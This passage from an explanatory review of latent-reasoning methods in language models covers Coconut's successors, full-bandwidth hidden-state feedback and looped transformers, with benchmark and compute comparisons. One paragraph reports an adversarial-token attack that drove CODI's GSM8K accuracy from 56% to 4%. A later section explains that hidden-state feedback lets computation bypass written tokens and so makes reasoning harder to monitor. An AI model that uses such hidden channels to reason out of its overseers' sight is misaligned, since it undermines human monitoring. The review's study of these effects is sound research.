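Coconut's successors mostly changed the training signal for the vectors. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes CODI as training a model that reasons in vectors both to give the right answer and to match the hidden states of a teacher that reasons in text. During training, SIM-CoT adds a second network that writes out each reasoning step from the corresponding vector.

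*Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* (Fan, Svete and Lee, 2026) compares these methods, and its own method, LOTUS, with reasoning in text at three model sizes. All the models were trained on the same expanded set of GSM8K-style problems, with reasoning steps written as short mathematical expressions. The table gives their accuracy on GSM8K.

| Model | Answer only | Text | CODI | CODI + SIM-CoT | LOTUS |
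|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million parameters | 19.1% | 42.7% | 42.0% | 42.6% | 44.1% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 28.8% | 58.4% | 52.7% | 56.1% | 57.3% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 38.3% | 71.5% | 60.8% | 62.3% | 70.0% |

CODI scores 0.7 points below text reasoning in the smallest model, 5.7 below at 1 billion parameters and 10.7 below at 3 billion. Adding SIM-CoT narrows these gaps to 0.1, 2.3 and 9.2 points. Fan and colleagues conclude that earlier latent methods fall further behind text as models grow past 1 billion parameters. At 3 billion, LOTUS is 1.5 points behind text, about a sixth of the gap with SIM-CoT, and adding CODI's training signal reduces this to 0.9.

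The growing gap is clear on GSM8K but not on three other sets of arithmetic problems. At 3 billion parameters, CODI averages 62.1% on those sets, the same as text reasoning, and LOTUS averages 63.9%. A trend based on one benchmark and three model sizes may not continue in models hundreds of times larger.

LOTUS has a rather different design from Coconut's. It places 150 blank positions between the question and the answer, in six blocks of 25, with one block for each written step. The model processes all of them at once, adds the resulting hidden states to the inputs and repeats this for six loops. During training, each position has to predict a particular token of the written solution. Afterwards the model answers from the hidden states without turning them into text.

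LOTUS cut the time spent on reasoning from 339 to 133 milliseconds per problem. When the written steps were full sentences instead of expressions, the time fell from 964 to 141 milliseconds, with nearly the same accuracy (68.1% for LOTUS and 68.4% for text). LOTUS is faster because it works in parallel, but it probably uses much more arithmetic than generating the text it replaces. Its six loops over 150 positions come to about 900 position updates, while Hao and colleagues' text model wrote about 25 tokens per GSM8K problem.

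*MUX* (Suleymanzade, Gozeten and colleagues, 2026) also gives each vector a target taken from written reasoning, but one vector covers a whole step. The target is a mixture of the step's tokens, weighted by position. For "2 + 2", the weights could be 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7, so "2" gets 5/7 and "+" gets 2/7. Only the first and third weights add up to 5/7, so the mixture preserves the order as well as the tokens. With equal weights, "2 + 2" and "2 2 +" would give the same mixture.

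MUX ranked first among latent methods in all 32 of its mathematical comparisons, which covered four language models, but this doesn't show how it compares with text reasoning in mathematics. On two search benchmarks, Suleymanzade and colleagues report that it beat both text reasoning and other latent methods.

Soft-token methods change the model less. Soft Thinking needs no training. It averages the embeddings of all the tokens in the vocabulary, weighted by the probability the model gives each one, and uses the average as the next input. Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026), in *The Illusion of Superposition?*, note that Soft Thinking's developers reported a slight improvement over text on mathematics, and that a later method, which uses reinforcement learning to train models to reason with such averages, performed about as well as text.

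Fan and colleagues say LOTUS is, to their knowledge, the first latent method to close the gap with written reasoning in a model with 3 billion parameters. However, *LLM Latent Reasoning as Chain of Superposition* (2025) reports that another latent method, Latent-SFT, consistently beat models fine-tuned on written reasoning across six mathematics benchmarks, with chains 2.7 to 5.5 times shorter.

How well latent reasoning compares with text reasoning depends on how good the text model is. *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) included a 1.5-billion-parameter text model, trained on the output of DeepSeek's R1, that answered 77% of a sample of GSM8K questions correctly. CoLaR, a latent method built on that text model, scored 27%. The text model also scored higher than a LOTUS model twice its size, although the two did not answer exactly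 the same set of questions. Matching a text model trained on short expressions is therefore much easier than matching one trained to reason at length.

### Why vectors are harder to train

A model learning to write out reasoning such as "3 × 12 = 36" gets a correction for each token, whereas a model trained with Coconut or CODI has to learn what to put in a vector mostly from the vector's effect on what comes later. When trained without the gradual stages, Coconut did slightly worse on GSM8K than the model that gave only an answer. In the earlier GPT-2 experiment by Chen, Leong and colleagues, the training signal weakened after the first vector, which suggests the same problem.

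Fan and colleagues tested this with LOTUS's architecture at 3 billion parameters. The model scored 63.3% on GSM8K when it learned only from final answers, 64.4% when they added CODI's training signal, and 70.0% when every position had its own target. Changing only the training therefore closed most of the gap to text. This is good evidence that much of text's advantage over earlier latent methods came from how the models were trained. But the targets came from written solutions, so the method still depends on reasoning that was first done in text.

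Fan and colleagues also blame sequential generation, which LOTUS avoids by refining all its positions together. Sequential generation mainly affects speed, though slow training may also limit how much a model trains on long chains. Some sequential computation still seems necessary, since models trained with two loops scored 14.6%, compared with 52.6% for four and 70.0% for six.

Vectors may also be less stable than words. If a model is about to write "36", a small error in its hidden state usually leaves the chosen token unchanged, and the next step starts from the exact embedding of "36". Coconut feeds the hidden state itself into the next step, so the error carries over. Fan and colleagues warn that vectors without a target can drift away from meaningful computation and make training unstable in larger models.

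Chen and colleagues found that latent models were also easier to mislead. They put five tokens in front of each question, using full access to the model's weights to choose tokens meant to cause a wrong answer. CODI's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 56% to 4%, while its base text model's fell from 41% to 25%. The misleading tokens changed the latent vectors substantially. But the experiment does not show how far ordinary small errors build up, because the attack searches for the worst possible input and the text model had not had the same training as CODI.

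Pretraining is another likely cause. It teaches a model to process word embeddings and rewards it for settling on one next token. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues gave Pythia-1B, a small open model, inputs that mixed the embeddings of several random tokens in equal parts. The model's uncertainty about the next token dropped sharply in the final layers. This drop grew steadily larger in copies saved during pretraining, while in an untrained copy uncertainty stayed high in every layer. A model pretrained this way may be poorly suited to inputs that represent several possibilities at once. Some researchers have therefore tried feeding hidden states back into the model during pretraining.

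### Whether trained models use the branches

In theory, a vector can hold several branches of a search. To test whether trained models use vectors this way, Rizvi-Martel and colleagues fine-tuned four pretrained models on ProsQA with Coconut and then removed the vectors. Accuracy should have fallen sharply if the vectors had been carrying out the search, but GPT-2 scored 99.0% with and without them, and the largest drop in any model was 1 point.

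They also tracked which concept each vector most resembled. In a model that reasons in text, the closest match is the correct next concept at first and becomes the final answer only at the end. In the Coconut model, the closest match was the final answer from the beginning. The model had apparently computed the answer while processing the question and then copied it from one vector to the next. This agrees with Hao and colleagues' own controls, in which models without vectors did nearly as well.

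Small models trained from scratch with vectors behaved differently. Without its vectors, a two-layer model's accuracy fell from 94.5% to 13.8%. The vectors gave most weight to the correct next point but also substantial weight to the other reachable points, much as in the graph example. Models that first learned to solve the task in text and then switched to vectors showed a similar pattern, so training on text cannot be the only reason the pretrained models failed to use branches.

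Reasoning in text does seem to have handicapped the small models that Zhu and colleagues trained from scratch on a subset of ProsQA. Two-layer models using Coconut solved nearly all the problems, while two-layer models reasoning in text solved about 75%. A 12-layer text model reached 83%. But the training text gave only the correct path, so the models never saw an example of trying a branch, failing and going back. Models trained on text that included such searches might have done better.

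The width of the vectors made a large difference, as the theory would predict. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues compared models of about 15 million parameters each. A model with two layers and vectors of 768 numbers scored 96.0%, while one with 12 layers and vectors of 320 numbers scored 72.4%. Removing the vectors lowered the narrower model's score by only about 2 points, so it barely used them.

Soft Thinking also failed the test. In QwQ-32B, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, replacing a mixture of tokens with its most likely token left the hidden states almost identical, with an average cosine similarity of 0.996 (1 means they point in the same direction). The mixtures were usually very close to a single token already. When a mixture did give substantial weight to several tokens, they were often punctuation marks or prepositions, which have little to do with exploring different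 solutions.

LOTUS gives some support to the idea that the vectors hold several branches of reasoning. Fan and colleagues looked for numbers that belong to a valid alternative solution but not to the one in the data. Such a number was among the model's top five predictions at some position 64% of the time, and was the top prediction 15% of the time. *LLM Latent Reasoning as Chain of Superposition* likewise claims that its vectors combine several chains of reasoning. These findings show that traces of other solutions are present, but to show that the model uses them, researchers would have to remove them and see whether its answers get worse.

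Suleymanzade and colleagues note that training each vector towards one written step may also make a model lose the ability to keep different possibilities open, while methods without such targets tend to learn shortcuts. They designed MUX to avoid this trade-off and prove that its mixtures can represent a whole set of search branches at once.

### Problems that are hard to put into words

Text might be a greater handicap when the problem is visual. A short description of a photograph leaves out most of its shapes, positions and textures, possibly including the detail that matters. In *Latent Visual Reasoning*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained a model to reconstruct the parts of an image relevant to a question, as vectors in the same form that its image encoder produces. The model alternates between these vectors and ordinary text. On MMVP, a benchmark of fine visual detail, it scored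 71.67%, compared with 66.67% for Qwen2.5-VL, a standard model that reasons in text.

The models in this comparison differ in their training as well as in whether they reason in vectors or text. Li and colleagues' model had extra training to learn which parts of an image were relevant to each question, and it also went through reinforcement learning. A text model with the same extra training might have improved as much.

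Chen and colleagues tested both kinds of model on samples of 100 to 150 questions from three visual benchmarks. On MMVP, the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL scored 72.67% and the latent model built on it scored 70.67%. The latent model's original advantage had disappeared, though a 2-point gap means little in so small a sample. On V*, another of the benchmarks, the latent model scored 72% and Qwen2.5-VL scored 42%.

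Replacing the visual vectors with zeros barely changed the latent models' accuracy, so the large gain on V* probably came from the additional training and not from anything in the vectors. A better test would train two copies of one model on the same images, with the same information about which regions matter, teaching one to reason in visual vectors and the other in words.

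## Feeding hidden states back during pretraining

Coconut and its successors replace the written token with a vector. When they perform worse than models that reason in text, the cause could as easily be the missing token as poor use of the vector. In August 2026, Wang and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, published a more direct test of the token bottleneck. Their full-bandwidth transformer still samples a token at every step and writes ordinary text, but the next forward pass also receives the top-layer hidden state that produced the token. The model keeps everything a standard transformer has, so the added hidden state should improve performance if the token bottleneck was limiting it.

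### The token as a gate

The model combines the two inputs like this:

input(t) = (W_H · h(t−1)) ⊙ σ(W_G · e(t))

As before, h is the top-layer hidden state and e is the embedding of the sampled token. W_H and W_G are learned square matrices, σ maps each number to a value between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies two lists number by number. The hidden state supplies the content, and the token determines what fraction of each number is kept, called the gate. If a number in the transformed hidden state is 2.0, a token with a gate of 0.9 for that number reduces it to 1.8, and a token with a gate of 0.1 reduces it to 0.2.

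Wang and colleagues chose a gate because they worried that a model could learn to ignore the hidden state if they added it to the embedding. A smaller test showed no sign of this, and addition worked about as well as the gate.

The model reads the prompt as usual. From the first sampled token on, the software feeds in this combination instead of the plain embedding and saves each new top-layer state for the next step. In the earlier multiplication example, the model would still write "68", but its bottom layer would also receive anything the top layer had already computed about the upcoming addition. On one H100 chip, the extra computation slowed generation from 214 to 209 tokens per second.

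A test with synthetic programs confirmed that the extra information reaches the lower layers. Each program set a variable to 0 or 1, ran some irrelevant operations and ended with a colon. The colon's embedding is always the same, so without feedback, a simple classifier given only the input to the first layer can do no better than chance at recovering the variable's value. With feedback from just the previous position, the classifier recovered the value every time. Wang and colleagues point out that this result does not show that the model uses the information.

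### Training many positions at once

In ordinary pretraining, a model processes every position of a text in parallel. Feeding hidden states back makes this harder because position 500 depends on the top-layer state from position 499, which depends on the one from position 498, and so on back to the start.

Wang and colleagues approximate the chain with a few passes, each of which processes all positions in parallel. The first pass is ordinary. For the second, they shift each top-layer state from the first pass one position to the right, combine it with the embedding there, and run the model again. A third pass does the same with the states from the second. After k passes, information can travel up to k − 1 tokens through the feedback. The training loss is the prediction error of the first pass plus the average error of the later ones.

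The training signal also runs backwards from each pass into the one before, so it teaches the model to produce hidden states useful at the next position. When the researchers blocked this backward signal, feeding hidden states back still helped, but much less. The hidden states could carry the same amount of information in both cases, so a good part of the benefit seems to come from training through the feedback connection.

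A training step with one pass takes 0.36 seconds, and each additional pass adds about 0.4 seconds. The first 75% of training therefore uses ordinary passes, and only the last quarter uses feedback. In the additional passes, a stretch of random length at the start of each text keeps its plain embeddings, to prepare the model for prompts that it reads without feedback.

### When the loop runs away

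A model trained with one or two steps of feedback has to run for hundreds of steps when it writes an answer. If each step multiplies a small error in the hidden state by 1.1, the error is 17 times as large after 30 steps, whereas if each step multiplies it by 0.9, only 4% of it is left. Training with two passes applies the feedback only once, so it does little to favour a loop that shrinks errors over one that amplifies them.

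Wang and colleagues trained a model on 200 billion tokens, using one pass for 75% of batches and two for the rest. The model predicted text well with two passes, but its loss became unstable with more. When they gave 3% of the batches a third pass, the loss stayed flat for 30 passes, and a longer test found no breakdown after 1,000.

The remedy failed at 400 billion tokens, where the same mixture became unstable again. Using four passes instead of three in the final stage fixed the instability, as did using three passes throughout the last quarter. The researchers chose these schedules by trial and error and can't explain why three passes are usually enough for the hidden states to settle.

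Other groups have trained with two passes and had no such trouble. Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2026) retrained the full-bandwidth design on a different kind of transformer with at most two passes, then ran it for 32. Its loss rose by only 0.0012 nats after the second pass and levelled off. (Loss in nats is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token, so a drop of 0.01 means p rises by about 1%.) Huang, Dwivedi and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier*, also trained with at most two passes, and found that running more than four at test time hardly changed the loss. Whether the loop runs away seems to depend on the architecture and the length of training, so 3% is not a general rule.

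Continuous feedback lacks the reset that sampling a token provides, so designers have to build in a substitute. Besides the extra passes, Wang and colleagues limit the size of the hidden state, add a little random noise to it during training, and use the same weights to embed input tokens and predict output tokens. Of these three measures, they tested only the noise separately, and it lowered the loss slightly without affecting stability. They suspect that keeping the token also helps the states settle quickly, because its embedding stays fixed from one pass to the next, whereas Coconut has no such fixed input.

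### Results at one billion parameters

The main models have 1 billion parameters and 24 layers, and were trained on up to 400 billion tokens. The larger run had two versions. One used the 3% mixture, which takes 1.28 times the compute of ordinary training, and the other used three passes throughout the last quarter of training, which takes 1.5 times. All the models in the table then trained on another 18 billion tokens of long texts and instructions.

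| Model and pretraining tokens | GSM8K | MATH-500 | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 200 billion | 62.9% | 42.4% | 37.2% | 38.6% |
| Full-bandwidth, 200 billion, feedback off | 64.5% | 43.8% | 42.5% | 38.4% |
| Full-bandwidth, 200 billion, feedback on | 67.9% | 45.6% | 45.1% | 39.8% |
| Standard, 400 billion | 68.4% | 46.4% | 44.9% | 40.3% |
| Full-bandwidth, 400 billion (1.5×), feedback off | 68.1% | 45.4% | 45.7% | 40.2% |
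| Full-bandwidth, 400 billion (1.5×), feedback on | 70.7% | 49.0% | 46.4% | 41.4% |
| Same model, prompt also read with feedback | 73.1% | 48.8% | 48.8% | 42.3% |
| Standard, 1 trillion | 70.1% | 47.4% | 50.0% | 41.9% |

The first two tests are mathematics problems, and the last two are programming tasks on which the model gets three attempts. Turning on feedback raised every score in both of these models. In the 400-billion-token version, it raised three of the four scores and slightly lowered the one on MATH-500.

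With feedback off, the larger model does about as well as a standard model trained on the same text, so its gains come from using feedback. On HumanEval, however, the smaller model beats the standard model by more than 5 points with feedback off, and turning feedback on adds only 2.5 more. Most of that improvement came from the extra training passes.

Wang and colleagues say their models with feedback match or approach standard models trained on roughly 1.5 times as many tokens. None of the standard models in the table was trained on exactly that many, so the figure requires some interpolation. Interpolation on a logarithmic scale puts the 200-billion-token model with feedback level with a standard model trained on 1.6 times as much data for MBPP. The multiple is 1.7 for MATH-500, 1.9 for GSM8K and slightly over 2 for HumanEval.

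Some of their other comparisons give larger ratios. On GSM8K, a full-bandwidth model before instruction tuning came close to a standard model trained on five times as much data. However, the standard run on 1 trillion tokens used batches four times as large as the other runs did, which may have affected how much it learned from its data. In tests that only require the model to read a text and predict or choose the continuation, a full-bandwidth model trained on 100 billion tokens matched a standard one trained on 400 billion. But it had to process each text three times, so part of its advantage came from extra computation at test time.

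If hidden states can hold intermediate results, a model should need to write less. Feedback often shortened the reasoning on MATH-500 before instruction tuning, when the prompt contained no worked examples. On a problem asking for the last non-zero digit of 137/500, the standard mode wrote out a long division of several hundred tokens, while the feedback mode went straight to 0.274. The effect is smaller when the prompt contains worked examples, and it shrinks again after instruction tuning. In a broader count on untuned models, the average solution fell from 242 to 235 tokens on GSM8K and from 620 to 607 on MATH-500, but rose from 132 to 138 on HumanEval. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model was copying the style of examples written by ordinary text reasoners. This is plausible, but nobody has yet tested it by training such a model on its own solutions.

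### Which state to return, and where

The top layer may not be the best source of feedback, because training shapes its output to predict the next token, which the next position receives anyway. Xiong and colleagues tested this by feeding back the output of one block of layers at a time while keeping everything else the same. The best source was block 7 in a model with 8 blocks and block 8 in a model with 10. The differences were small, about 0.004 nats. *T^2MLR* (2026) describes a related design that returns a middle-layer state to an earlier layer, on the grounds that abstract computation takes place in the middle of the network.

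Xiong and colleagues' own method, Attention Latent Feedback, combines several sources instead of choosing one. Both operations in each layer receive their usual input plus a weighted average of what the previous position computed at the same depth and above. The model learns the weights, which can change from token to token, and how much of the average to mix in, starting from 1%. A separate connection adds the previous top-layer state to the token's embedding. All of these values are available before the next token begins, so generating a token still takes one pass, with about 1.1% more arithmetic.

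They compared this with the full-bandwidth design in three mixture-of-experts models, which use only a few of their sub-networks for each token. Both methods started from the same standard model and were used for the last quarter of training.

| Total parameters | Standard | Full-bandwidth | Attention Latent Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 billion | 2.058 | 2.045 | 2.033 |
| 2.6 billion | 1.940 | 1.926 | 1.917 |
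| 4.0 billion | 1.846 | 1.832 | 1.824 |

The figures are losses in nats, so lower is better. Across seventeen tasks, the largest model averaged 45.1% as a standard transformer, 46.3% with full-bandwidth feedback and 47.0% with Attention Latent Feedback. The learned weights were mostly on nearby depths. When the researchers replaced them with a plain average of the four nearest outputs, the method kept 89% to 94% of its improvement in loss. The benefit therefore comes largely from feeding each layer outputs from slightly further up, rather than from sending the final layer's output back to the bottom.

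PonderLM-2 (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2025, *Pretraining LLM with Latent Thoughts in Continuous Space*) uses more computation for the same idea. The model processes a token, feeds the resulting hidden state back as an additional input position, and only then predicts the next token. Every token takes two forward passes, and the KV cache grows twice as fast. A 1.4-billion-parameter model trained this way on 300 billion tokens averaged 58.5% on nine tasks with no examples in the prompt, compared with 57.3% for a standard model twice the size trained on the same text.

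A smaller experiment with 1.4-billion-parameter models helps separate the effect of the extra position from the effect of what it contains. The standard model's perplexity on held-out text was 9.04. Inserting a fixed "pause" token after each word, which adds computation but no information, reduced it to 8.58. Inserting the hidden state instead reduced it to 7.89, below the 8.23 of a standard model twice the size. By this measure, the extra position explains about 40% of the gain and the hidden state explains the rest.

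However, Zeng and colleagues matched these models on training text and on the compute needed to generate an answer, not on training compute. During training, PonderLM-2 runs each text through the model once, then refines all the hidden states two to four times on a sequence twice as long. With three refinements, the model processes at least seven times as many positions as in ordinary training. The 1.4-billion-parameter model reached the standard model's final loss with 62% less text, but it would still have needed more than two and a half times as much forward computation.

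### Equal training compute

The full-bandwidth models still show an advantage on most tests after a rough correction for compute. Pretraining them took 1.28 times as much compute as pretraining the standard models, and instruction tuning widened the gap because it used three passes per batch instead of one. Across both stages, the 200-billion-token model processed the equivalent of 310 billion tokens. A standard model with that budget could have pretrained on 292 billion tokens, or 1.46 times as many. All four interpolated ratios for the 200-billion-token model are above that, ranging from 1.6 to just over 2. For the 400-billion-token model, which used more compute, the corresponding threshold is 1.59, and its ratios exceed that on three of the four tests but not on HumanEval. The margins are modest for benchmarks this noisy, and Wang and colleagues did not train a standard model with exactly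 matched compute.

Xiong and colleagues trained such models at the smallest of their three model sizes. This table shows the loss of each method when the standard model uses the same additional compute to train on new text.

| Training compute | Standard, more text | Full-bandwidth | Attention Latent Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25× | 2.0395 | 2.0442 | 2.0346 |
| 1.5× | 2.0262 | 2.0426 | 2.0324 |

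At 1.25 times the compute, full-bandwidth feedback does worse than training on more text, and Attention Latent Feedback does better. Both gaps are about 0.005 nats, which is close to a tie, since the researchers report elsewhere that two independently trained base models differed by 0.011. At 1.5 times the compute, where the feedback models use a third training pass, both do worse than training on more text. This result is clearer for the full-bandwidth design, which trails by 0.016 nats.

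This retest does not quite settle the matter for the original design. Xiong and colleagues left out the plain stretch at the start of each text because the loss was lower without it. Their 4.0-billion-parameter model activates only 162 million parameters for each token. They also measured loss, whereas Wang and colleagues got their strongest results on mathematics and programming, where the model writes long answers and uses the feedback loop many times.

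Huang and colleagues compared repeating the same text with feeding hidden states back as ways to use extra compute once new text runs out. They trained models of 60 million to 778 million parameters, varied the amount of unique text and the number of repetitions, and tuned the models with and without feedback separately. Their version adds the hidden state to the embedding and uses feedback in 85% of training steps from the start, which takes 1.20 to 1.27 times as much compute per token as training without feedback.

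With a budget of two ordinary runs through the text, feedback needed 8% more compute than repetition to reach the same loss when there were 12.5 unique tokens per parameter. It needed 15% to 18% less at 100 tokens per parameter, and 44% to 48% less at 400. This is because a model short of text still learns a lot from a second reading, while a small model with plenty of text gains little from one and benefits more from making each pass more capable. Developers today usually have far more than 12.5 tokens per parameter. Among the models of 1 to 10 billion parameters in the researchers' survey, the median was 1,040, including repetitions.

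All those savings assume that the model's size is fixed. Huang and colleagues estimate that feedback improves a model about as much as adding 10% to 19% more parameters would, but increases training compute as much as adding 20% to 27% would. By their fitted formula, a larger standard transformer trained with the same compute on the same text would therefore reach a slightly lower loss in every case they fitted. But the larger model would be slower and need more memory each time someone used it, which is the main practical argument for feedback. A company that serves a model to many users may be willing to pay more for training to keep the model small.

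These studies give an estimate, uncorrected for compute, of how much more training data a model needs because of the token bottleneck. In experiments by Xiong and colleagues, a standard model needed 1.18 times as much text to match a feedback model of the same size with the full-bandwidth design, and 1.38 times as much to match one with Attention Latent Feedback. Huang and colleagues found a ratio of about 1.2 for a single run through 50 tokens per parameter, and the results from Wang and colleagues imply 1.6 to 2 on reasoning tasks. These ratios include the effect of the additional training passes, so they overstate the effect of the bottleneck itself for the designs tested. A better design could still raise them, as the increase from 1.18 to 1.38 suggests.

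There is little evidence from larger models. No one in these studies pretrained a dense feedback model (one that uses all its parameters for every token) with more than 1.4 billion parameters from scratch. Zeng and colleagues converted Llama-3-3B, an existing 3-billion-parameter model, by training it on another 5 billion tokens. It averaged 66.2% without examples in the prompt, compared with 65.2% for a copy trained on the same text without latent steps. Huang and colleagues fitted their formula to models of up to 271 million parameters and predicted the losses at 778 million to within 0.3%, but frontier models are hundreds or thousands of times larger.

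Feedback also complicates fast generation and reinforcement learning. Many systems speed up generation by predicting several tokens at once, but the full-bandwidth design can't do this in its current form because each token depends on the previous token's hidden state. Reinforcement learning often involves scoring text that an earlier copy of the model wrote. A standard transformer can score all of it in one parallel pass, but a feedback model would have to process it token by token or use an approximation.

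### Serial depth during generation

Feeding hidden states back to the bottom layer doesn't add sequential steps when the model generates an answer. To write 500 tokens, a standard model with 24 layers and a full-bandwidth model of the same depth both run 12,000 layers one after another, because each token depends on the last.

Feedback reduces how much of that sequence a person can inspect, because it opens a path that bypasses the written tokens. The longest hidden stretch grows from 24 layers to the full 12,000. By the formula from Sheffield and colleagues, opaque serial depth rises from about 1,800 to about 890,000. Wang and colleagues accept that this makes a chain of thought harder to monitor and suggest building tools that read the hidden states directly.

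One of their experiments indicates that the model makes little use of this depth so far. They took four solutions to MATH-500 problems, averaging 420 tokens, and tried to reconstruct the KV cache from the text alone with a few parallel passes. After three passes, in which feedback can travel only two tokens, the reconstructed cache gave the same most likely next token as the original at 99.88% of positions. Longer chains of hidden feedback were possible, but they made almost no difference to what the model wrote. The model had been trained with only a few steps of feedback, and nobody has yet tested whether reinforcement learning on long solutions would teach it to use more.

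## Doing more computation between written tokens

A developer can also have the model do more computation before it writes each token, without increasing the amount of information the token carries. A looped transformer does this by running some of its layers several times in a row. It carries a hidden state only from one loop to the next at a single position, then samples a token as usual, whereas the full-bandwidth transformer carries a hidden state from one token to the next.

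### Eight layers run as 132

In *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025), Geiping, McLeish and colleagues trained a looped model with 3.5 billion parameters on 800 billion tokens of general text, code and scientific writing. It has only eight layers. Two at the bottom (the prelude, P) turn the text into hidden states, four in the middle (the recurrent block, R) run as many times as the user chooses, and two at the top (the coda, C) predict the next token:

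e = P(x)

s(0) = random numbers

s(i) = R(e, s(i−1)), for i = 1 to r

p = C(s(r))

Here x is the text, r is the number of loops and p is the probabilities for the next token. With 32 loops, each token goes through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers. The loop is more stable because the block receives e again in every loop and starts the first loop from random numbers, so that it learns to settle on the same result from any starting point.

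The researchers drew a random number of loops for each training sequence, usually below the average but occasionally far above it. To save memory, they calculated the training signal through only the last eight loops (truncated backpropagation).

More loops help most on problems with several steps. With a single loop, the finished model solves none of the GSM8K problems, even when it can write out its reasoning. With 32 loops it solves 35% to 42%, depending on how strictly the researchers match its answers. On HellaSwag, where the model picks the most plausible continuation of a short passage, its score rises from 43% with four loops to 65% with 16 and then hardly changes.

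Geiping and colleagues also trained an ordinary model with the same number of parameters on 180 billion tokens. It solved about 2% of GSM8K, while the looped model solved 9% to 10% after the same number of tokens. But the ordinary model did far less computation. The researchers estimated that training the looped model took about as much computation as training an ordinary model with 32 billion parameters.

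Their results include a version of OLMo 2 of that size, also trained on 800 billion tokens, which allows a rough comparison at equal compute.

| Test | Looped, 3.5 billion parameters | OLMo 2, 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (academic knowledge; guessing gives 25%) | 31.4% | 59.5% |
| ARC Challenge (science questions) | 38.2% | 54.7% |
| HellaSwag | 65.2% | 79.9% |
| MATH (competition problems) | 12.6% | 5.7% |
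| HumanEval (programming) | 23.2% | 17.7% |
| MBPP (programming) | 24.8% | 19.8% |

The looped model does better at mathematics and programming and much worse on tests that depend on knowledge. This is consistent with loops adding computation but no new weights for storing facts. However, the two models were trained on different data, and part of the pattern may come from how much code and mathematics each dataset contained.

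### Equal parameters and equal compute

Most work on looping compares models with the same number of parameters without controlling for the extra computation, according to *SMELT* (2026), a study from Tsinghua University, ByteDance and others. One example is Ouro, a looped model with up to 2.6 billion parameters. It repeats its whole stack of layers and matches or beats much larger models on reasoning tests, but every loop adds computation when the model runs.

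A developer who can afford to run 20 layers per token could give each layer its own weights, or store fewer layers and repeat some of them. Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, compared four such designs. All of them have two separate layers at each end. The 16 in the middle are 16 different layers, 8 layers run twice, 4 run four times, or 2 run eight times. The researchers trained 116 models and fitted this formula to their losses:

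L = E + A · (N_once + r^φ · N_rec)^(−α) + B · D^(−β)

N_once is the number of parameters that the model uses once per token, N_rec is the number in the repeated block, r is the number of loops and D is the number of training tokens. The rest are fitted constants. If φ were 1, repeating a block would be as good as adding new ones, and if it were 0, repeating would add nothing. The fitted value was 0.46, so a block run four times is worth about 1.9 blocks (4 to the power 0.46) but takes as much compute to run as four. In the researchers' example, a model with 410 million parameters and four loops performs like an ordinary model with 580 million, but takes as much compute to train as one with a billion.

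At equal compute, loops made the models worse in every case. Loss was 0.03 to 0.06 nats higher with two loops and 0.09 to 0.12 nats higher with eight. The gap remained in a test that used about 20 times the compute of the largest run in the main set.

But φ depends on the design of the loop. Truncated backpropagation, the shortcut that Geiping and colleagues used, lowered φ to 0.38. Passing several parallel hidden states from loop to loop raised it to 0.65. Part of the disadvantage of looping may therefore come from a bottleneck in what the model passes from one loop to the next.

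At equal compute, the looped models also have fewer parameters, and the one with four loops has about 41% as many as its ordinary counterpart. In a mixture-of-experts model, a developer can make up for this by adding sub-networks (experts), which adds parameters with little effect on the compute per token. Lee, Biloki and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Layers are Critical to Scaling Looped Language Models*, found that looped models with experts improve faster with scale than a standard transformer, while looped models without experts do not. However, their standard transformer had no experts, and *SMELT* notes that an unlooped mixture-of-experts model still had a lower loss than the looped one.

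*SMELT* matches ordinary and looped models on compute per token, total parameters and KV cache size at the same time. One ordinary model has 12 layers, a hidden state of 1,280 numbers and 192 experts per layer. Its looped counterpart runs the middle six layers twice, so each token goes through 18 layers in total. To compensate, the researchers narrowed the hidden state to 1,056 numbers, then raised the number of experts per layer to 288 to restore the lost parameters. The looped model uses about 3% more compute per token and has 0.4% more parameters, and its cache size is within 4% of the ordinary model's.

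Looping then reduced loss in a smaller test, from 1.945 nats without loops to 1.926 with two, 1.939 with three and 1.936 with four. With more than two loops, the model had to be so much narrower that part of the gain disappeared. The researchers scaled the two-loop design up to 54 billion parameters and estimated that it saved 7% to 10% of training compute for training runs of 10²⁰ operations and 15% to 18% for runs of 10²¹, depending on how small a share of its parameters the model used for each token. These estimates are uncertain. The 95% interval for the 15% figure runs from 8% to 25%, and at 10²² operations, which is beyond the data, two of the three intervals extend down to zero.

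The looped models scored higher on benchmarks than their lower loss alone would predict, and among the kinds of training text, they improved most on code. It is less clear why a second pass helps. Lee and colleagues credit the routing, which sends a token to different experts the second time, but *SMELT* finds that the experts used in the two passes overlap substantially and that the second pass mostly strengthens the first. The second pass also shifts attention towards more relevant tokens and away from the opening tokens of a text, where attention tends to collect regardless of what they are.

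Models that do the same amount of arithmetic can run at different speeds, since 18 narrow layers in sequence can take longer than 12 wide ones. *SMELT* cites another group that matched training time instead of arithmetic, in models of 6 and 20 billion parameters. That group also found that looping helps and that two loops work best.

The best number of loops is higher when a developer is limited by memory rather than compute. *Parcae* (2026) fixes the number of parameters and finds that the best number of loops grows roughly as the 0.4 power of training compute, so ten times the compute calls for about 2.5 times as many loops. Adding loops after training gives diminishing returns.

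### Four streams for each token

WeChat AI's *Hidden Decoding at Scale* (2026) adds computation by turning each token into several entries in the sequence, called streams, each with its own table of embeddings. With four streams, the token "68" enters the model as four different vectors at four successive positions. They go through the layers together, and only the last one predicts the next token. The other three have no target of their own, but the last stream and later tokens can use their results through attention.

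A sequence four times as long would normally need 16 times as much computation for attention. WeChat AI avoids most of this increase by having each stream attend only to its own earlier entries in most layers and mixing the streams in just a few.

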